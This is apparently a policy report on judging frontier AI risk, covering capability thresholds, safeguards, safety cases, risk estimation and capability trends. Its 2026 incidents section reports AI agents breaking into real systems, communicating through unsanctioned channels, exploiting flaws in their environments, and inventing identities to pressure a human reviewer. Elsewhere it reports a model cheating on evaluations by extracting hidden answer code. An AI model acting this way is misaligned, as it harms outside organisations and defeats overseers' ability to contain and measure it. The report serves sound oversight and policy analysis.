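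Some of the trial's detailed findings also agree with those of the UK AI Security Institute. Participants struggled to assemble DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and the Institute found that models had trouble designing the DNA constructs involved from start to finish. The Institute rated models as up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments, but the trial's participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and watching someone handle cells probably teaches things that text can't.

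Neither study can show whether today's models have crossed a threshold. The Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, and the newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, so these models predate Astra by about a year or more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, but people may have become better at using AI since the trial. Because the trial tested novices, it provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns well-funded teams with trained scientists.

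The trial shows that a company can't infer how dangerous a model is from a high score on a biology test. A threshold based on such scores could be too cautious about novices and still miss what experts could do with the same model.

### How much safeguards achieve

Safeguards have improved. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to bypass the newer one's protections for certain kinds of malicious request. It also found weaknesses in every system it tested. Whether the added difficulty is enough depends on who is attacking, since it may stop an amateur but only delay a state.

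OpenAI reported that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyber-attacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds other layers, including filters outside the model and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. But to show how much risk remains, OpenAI would need to know how often all the layers fail together. Its framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and gives no figure.

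A company's safeguards also cover only its own models. In late 2025, the best models that anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best closed models, according to outside data in the Institute's report. If a downloadable model reaches the same ability without similar protections, an attacker can switch to it. Google DeepMind counts the availability of such models as a possible reason to release its own, because its own would then add little risk. This is reasonable for one company's decision, but it doesn't reduce the risk of attacks that use the other models.

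### "Cannot rule out"

Companies sometimes act as if a model has crossed a threshold before they have shown that it has. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then tightened security around the model, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

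Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse, known as ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. Its July 2026 policy commits it to maintaining or improving those protections.

This kind of caution makes sense when waiting for proof would be expensive. Suppose precautions cost £1 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if the model is dangerous. They are worth taking if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent. A company that waited for proof would go without them even if the chance were 90 per cent.

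"Cannot rule out" could describe a chance of 2 per cent or 95 per cent. Extra monitoring might be enough at 2 per cent, but at 95 per cent a company should probably be asking whether to continue at all. As models improve, companies will be able to rule out fewer dangerous abilities, so the phrase will become less useful for telling one model from another.

In Astra's case, better evidence arrived within weeks. The model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

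The early caution was justified, but what followed is harder to judge from outside. The framework required OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. By the time it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, it had decided that its safeguards were good enough. That decision may well have been right, but OpenAI had written the threshold, run the main tests, designed the safeguards and judged them sufficient while it had a product to release.

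### The case for thresholds

Capability thresholds allow faster decisions than risk estimates do. OpenAI reached its August conclusion one evening and announced it the next day. To estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyber-attack, it would first have needed figures for how many attackers there are, which targets they would choose and how long defenders take to repair flaws. Experts would have disputed all of these figures, and Astra would have kept running in the meantime. A threshold also lets people who disagree about the probability of disaster agree on what to do if a model can break into a well-protected computer by itself.

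Outsiders can also check a threshold if its wording is specific enough. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a single high-level goal. "Many" is vague, but another tester with access to the model could repeat much of the testing. The biology thresholds are much harder to check, because applying "meaningful" and "significantly" requires a judgement about how far the chance of success has to rise. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds.

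Thresholds therefore seem to work best as warnings, particularly in cybersecurity, where a tester can watch the model perform a dangerous task. They are a weak basis for treating everything below them as acceptable, which is how Google DeepMind's framework uses them. Its alert thresholds provide some margin, but only if the tests detect the ability.

### Safety cases

Companies have begun to supplement thresholds with safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can examine. Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical level, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each of its thresholds. OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, according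 to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

A safety case improves on a bare test score because the company has to explain why the score supports its conclusion, and a critic can attack the weakest step. But it doesn't remove the need for a risk model, because somebody still has to estimate how much risk remains to judge whether a system is "safe enough". Doubts about individual claims also add up. If an argument needs five claims to be true and reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each, they should be only about 77 per cent confident in all five, assuming the doubts are independent (0.95⁵ = 0.774). A risk model could supply some of the missing evidence and cover what a safety case for a single system leaves out, such as the combined risk from several companies' models.

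The quality of the argument depends heavily on who reviews it. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and intends to make outside review routine. For now, it commits to a full outside review only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions.

### What governments ask for

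The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use both thresholds and risk estimates. They must write scenarios for each serious risk, model it with at least state-of-the-art methods, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They must also define risk tiers, mainly as capability thresholds, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached, and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

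On paper, the Code fills much of the gap in the companies' own frameworks, but a lot depends on enforcement because it accepts estimates in words as well as numbers. A company could formally meet the requirement by describing a risk as "low", without giving a figure that anyone could check. The duty to predict when a model will pass the next tier is more demanding, since a predicted date can turn out to be wrong.

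The British department that oversees AI has not published an equivalent. An MP asked in January 2026 whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability in frontier AI that would trigger action, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Narayan answered that his department "does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in risk domains owned by other departments". He wrote that those weapons are a matter for the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence, which are also responsible for defining thresholds for harm.

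He did not say whether any of them had defined one. AISI can therefore report that AI helps novices write a virus protocol, but other parts of government are responsible for deciding how much help is too much. There may be good reasons to keep a threshold for weapons secret, but if one exists, Parliament cannot know whether a model has already crossed it.

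## Estimating the chance of events that have never happened

Capability thresholds let a company act without estimating the probability of a disaster. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing one would still want to know the probability, but there is no record from which to calculate it for the gravest outcomes. For example, people have never lost control of an AI system on a scale that threatened a whole society. Narayan did not give a probability when asked about loss of control in December 2025, but said that many experts took the possibility seriously.

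In 1921 the economist Frank Knight limited the word "risk" to cases where the probability can be worked out, as when insurers use thousands of past house fires to calculate the chance of another. He used "uncertainty" for cases with nothing comparable to count, such as investing in an untried invention, but engineers call these "risk" too.

Whether loss of control has a probability depends on what "probability" means. It can mean a chance, which is a fact about the world, such as how often a type of valve sticks. It can also mean a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is given the evidence. Kaplan and Garrick chose the second meaning. Anyone can have a degree of belief about something that has never happened, but other people have little reason to adopt it until they know what it is based on.

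Someone with thin evidence can also give a range. If the dam engineer could defend any figure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, she can call every probability in that range admissible, meaning that her evidence doesn't rule it out. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, but warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several factors of ten. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent, which is the right figure for a single bet but matches neither possibility. Nearly all of that average comes from the 10 per cent figure, so people who disagree should mostly argue about whether that figure is credible.

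### What clean tests can show

Testers can measure some chances directly. If a model fails each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. A model that fails once in a hundred runs would pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). At that failure rate, a model used a million times a day would fail about 10,000 times a day. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

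The runs also have to be independent, which is doubtful for AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had used an unsanctioned channel. When agents can share what they find, their runs are no longer independent. Agents that never communicate may still all make the same mistake, because they are copies of the same model. If 300 runs provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, the upper bound rises from 1 to 10 per cent.

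Failure rates measured in tests may also differ from those in real use. The measured rate could be too low if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. It could be too high because testers often switch off safeguards that ordinary users would have, and because a model that treats its situation as simulated may do things it would otherwise refuse. More runs under the same conditions wouldn't show whether the rate is too low or too high.

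### When the reasoning may be wrong

A company might claim a much lower risk than its tests can support, by arguing from how its model and safeguards work. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any such estimate is really the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one, the full probability is:

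P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Take a safety case that puts the risk at one in a million. Its reviewers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe if it is. The result is:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

This is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the company's estimate. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the company's estimate to 1 in a billion would barely change the total.

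A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. American weapon designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons from a nuclear test in 1954 and got 15, because they had left one of the reactions out of their model.

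Physicists also made a mistake in the safety argument for an American particle collider. They reasoned partly from the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. Five years after the collider started up, two other researchers noticed that nobody could have observed a destroyed Earth, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower than the original. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the overall estimate depends heavily on P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate.

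In general, an unknown flaw could just as well make an estimate too high as too low, but an estimate of one in a million has almost no room to fall and plenty of room to rise. With an estimate of 10 per cent, the correction would hardly matter.

Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that by this standard nobody can ever show that anything is safe. They say independent arguments reduce the chance that all of them are wrong. Physicists gave three reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva would not destroy the Earth. The black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. And if they lost their charge and could grow quickly, black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

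That analysis gave no probability, but one of its co-authors, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of a mistake in the physics is far greater, so the number is almost useless as an estimate of the real risk.

AI companies will find it harder to produce independent arguments. A company might cite its test results, its monitoring and the model's good record in use, but a model that was deceiving people could undermine all three. If reviewers thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the company's reasoning was flawed, and a 10 per cent chance of the event if it was, they would put the risk at 1 in 100 or more, however low the company's own estimate was. The formula is a good defence against false reassurance, but reviewers still have to guess the numbers that go into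 it.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the principle that a legitimate government must justify limits on people's freedom, such as restrictions on the open release of AI models, in terms that reasonable people could accept. A probability by itself is not enough to justify such limits, so whoever produced it must be able to explain it.

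They then argue that forecasters have only three ways to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and that all of them fail. The first is to count similar events in the past. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but we can't infer from either whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and how governments will respond to it.

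That leaves personal judgement, which differs enormously between people. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which participants estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. Participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other questions, mostly in geopolitics.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
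|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', and the middle half of the experts' estimates covers a 48-fold range. Few participants changed their minds, although they could win money by persuading others. The tournament is four years old, so it predates today's models. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. His is one estimate from a field that attracts people who are worried about AI, but it is close to the experts' upper quartile and covers a much shorter period. All these figures are for extinction, and the probability of losing control of AI could be higher because that could happen without killing everyone.

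Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better. This overstates the difficulty, because the calculation pools all their forecasts, and a tester could look only at the events that the second forecaster put at 1 per cent. Out of 2,000 such events, about 10 would happen instead of the expected 20, and the bias would start to show. But the test would have to use other kinds of events, and someone who is good at forecasting elections may not be good at forecasting extinction.

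Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

Hickman's reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), defends the forecasters. She worked at Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she had a stake in the answer. She points out that nuclear escalation has no good set of past cases either, and people still have to judge how likely it is. Her main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which Metaculus forecasters put at 34 per cent in mid-December and around 70 per cent two weeks before it happened. Those forecasts are impressive, but the forecasters had troop movements to follow and the question was settled within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

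Her better argument is that beliefs are easier to check when they are stated as numbers rather than in words like "negligible". She imagines a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million but would move to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyber-attack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance. These figures can't all be right, because a 1 per cent chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. Hickman's slip helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

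Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident of this either. They had already argued that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a reasonable rule, but it isn't evidence that restrictions would make things worse, and it doesn't settle how much precaution is sensible in the meantime.

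Their case is convincing against treating 3 per cent, or any other single figure, as an established fact, but less convincing against using a range. A doctoral researcher in AI risk, commenting on Gary Marcus's newsletter, advises people to start with the decision and ask how high the probability would have to be to change it. If a safeguard is justified at any risk above 0.1 per cent, the two medians in the tournament lead to the same choice. If it is justified only above 2 per cent, they lead to different choices, and the government has no good way to tell which group is right.

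### Learning from near misses

Engineers can often estimate the rate of a disaster that hasn't happened by studying accident precursors, events that complete some of the steps towards it. The calculation has two parts:

rate of disaster = rate of precursors × chance that the remaining protections fail, given a precursor

Say the river has never flooded the town in 50 years of records, but has come within a hand's breadth of the top of the wall five times. The engineer estimates that when the water gets that high, it goes over one time in twenty. The yearly chance of a flood is then 5/50 × 1/20, or 0.5 per cent. If she knew only that there had been no floods in 50 years, the 3/n rule would give her an upper bound of 6 per cent a year, twelve times as high.

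Ord and colleagues recommend a related check for risk models that also predict how often smaller accidents should happen, which is to compare that prediction with the record. For either method, the engineer has to decide what counts as a precursor and know how many times one could have occurred. The precursor method also needs a defensible estimate of how likely the remaining protections are to fail.

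### The AI agent incidents of 2026

Risk modellers can study several near misses involving AI agents from 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An OpenAI team had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission and, in May, an agent using an improvised message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by exploiting flaws in their environment.

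On 19 June another OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved non-public data and that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching "billions" of agent runs. OpenAI notified the Australian agency on 10 September and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

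The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models had been wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

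The British government's testers at AISI also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents in one of its tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in late July. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyber-attacks.

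People had foreseen part of this, since loss of control had been in AISI's remit from the start. But the usual risk model for cyber-attacks, like the hospital example, starts with a human attacker, and these incidents had none. The agents were doing work that their developers or testers had given them. OpenAI's High threshold required safeguards before release, which was too late for agents in internal tests. Anthropic wrote that an exercise with only fictional targets may look low-risk, and that "we need to change how we model such threats". AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it was too slow to reconsider as the models improved.

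The incidents do not give a consistent rate. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, which is roughly 1,900 times as high. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21 per cent for that model. Five other models produced no such actions in a total of 44 runs, but their rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent by the 3/n rule, which assumes that the runs were independent. They may not have been, since one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

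Much of the difference probably comes from the test conditions and what each organisation counted. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model looked for outside targets after having trouble reaching the simulated one. The most informative denominator would therefore be the number of runs with both an open connection and an unreachable target, which could be far smaller than 141,006. AISI's instructions sometimes led agents to believe, wrongly, that they couldn't solve the task within the rules, though some misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it. None of these rates applies to ordinary use, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

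There is not even a rough rate for OpenAI's incidents. The "billions" of runs can't serve as a denominator without knowing how many of them gave an agent the chance to reach a real system, and how reliably the search would have found a break-in. The number of incidents is also uncertain. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warning signs in May and June. The total also depends on what is counted as one incident. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records Anthropic's three break-ins as one event, whereas AISI listed 19 separate actions in a single test. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA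 governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan from the chair of the science committee, asks whether the reporting requirements for such incidents are adequate.

The incidents are evidence even without a rate. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it was. Someone might have thought there was a 10 per cent chance that AI companies' containment was generally poor, and that the chance of an incident like this within the year was 50 per cent if containment was poor and 5 per cent if it was sound. After the attack, they should put the chance that containment is poor at about 53 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.095).

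But poor containment is only an early step towards a catastrophe, and much less is known about the later steps. Some protections worked in these incidents. The reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. In one of Anthropic's cases, a public software library automatically removed a harmful package that the model had uploaded, though only after 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. A lasting loss of control would also require an agent to keep going after people tried to shut it down. Even if ten out of ten shutdowns succeeded, the upper bound on the chance of the next one failing would be 26 per cent, and the next agent may be more capable.

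METR wants independent investigators to find out whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wants them to check whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The answers would help modellers estimate how likely the remaining protections are to fail, which they can't learn by counting incidents.

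## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

The AI agents of 2028 will probably be more capable than the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and a government planning for them needs to estimate how much more. Most estimates extend a past trend, usually METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that researchers and investors study METR's chart for signs of a slowdown and OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest score on it.

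### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length here means the time a skilled person needs to do the task. The model usually works several times faster.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing stock trades run much faster, takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks. They gave each AI model about eight attempts at every task and scored the results by computer.

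The next step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.86, a plausible value, would succeed at about 89 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and just over a third of 24-hour tasks.

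The 50 per cent chance is an average across tasks of that length, so a model may do much better or worse on any one of them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The task lengths are for a person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer, because METR's professionals had little background on the tasks.

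Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits an exponential trend. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double along that trend. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240, as horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. To extrapolate, multiply today's horizon by 2 once for every doubling time that passes:

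future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time)

### From February 2026 to the end of 2027

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates using 228 tasks. It estimated a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of about four months from METR's data since late 2024, using the 80 per cent horizon.

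Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The table projects that figure forward at three of these rates.

| Doubling time | After six months | After a year | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 50 hours | 206 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Four months | 34 hours | 96 hours | 620 hours |
| 196 days | 23 hours | 44 hours | 140 hours |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 2.2 | 4.7 | 19 |

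At 40 hours a week, 140 hours is three and a half weeks of work, and 2,700 hours is about 16 months. The nineteen-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of fit. A longer window includes more models, but the older ones may have little bearing on how companies build AI now. A shorter window is more relevant, but a few unusual models can change the result.

The starting point is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Starting from 5 hours with the slowest growth gives 58 hours at the end of 2027, and starting from 66 hours with the fastest growth gives nearly 15,000, though neither extreme is likely.

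The estimated trend also depends on which tasks are used. For models released since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and its new ones gave 131. With the new tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent.

Some of the measured growth may also have been unusually easy to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model that goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Leading models went through this easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 (about 4 minutes) and o1 in late 2024 (about 40 minutes). The easy range can't explain all of the recent speed, because the horizon later grew from about 3 hours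 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later. That is a doubling every three months, or every eight months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons in one respect. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with various assumptions about the human times. The horizons changed by as much as a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

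### AISI's cyber trend

The AI Security Institute applies the same method to hacking. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. The institute uses an 80 per cent success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Experts timed over a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

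In November 2025 the Institute estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9, so a minister who relied on the November estimate would have expected less than half as much growth as one who relied on the February estimate.

The February estimate was based on more models and covered the period since late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single outlier explains the faster rate.

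In May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so at five of them. The longest task takes experts 12 hours, so the Institute could tell that the models were ahead of the trend but not how far. The Institute keeps the token limit partly because models succeed too often without it to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but it also makes the published horizons understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

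The Institute also tests models on two simulated company networks with no active defenders, where the models have to carry out a whole attack after getting in. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The version the Institute tested earlier did less well, so a trend based on release dates can miss improvements between versions of the same model.

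AISI says its curve is not a prediction or "a fixed law". Its later testing is useful even without a reliable doubling time. AISI found that an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If that gap lasts, defenders have about half a year between when an ability first appears and when it reaches models whose safeguards users can remove.

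### Where the measurements run out

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Above that level, the measurements can show that AI capability is high but not whether it is still rising.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) describes several tests approaching saturation in 2025. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 per cent in less than a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it rose from 75 to 85 per cent, leaving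 only 15 points to gain. Time horizons were supposed to avoid this problem because they are measured in hours, which have no upper limit, but METR has a limited supply of long tasks to test models on.

Cheating is a newer difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50 per cent horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles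 every four months.

A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 per cent, although they doubled at almost the same rate. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a horizon of two or three hours at 80 per cent. A hospital might want 99 per cent, which METR can't measure without many more short tasks.

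METR's latest position, set out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), is that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse when a task requires judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

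METR has been trying other measures. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, and the two best made the training 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. These results are much less impressive than a 12-hour time horizon, though the human contributors had already found most of the easy gains and newer models may do better.

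### Benchmark tasks and real work

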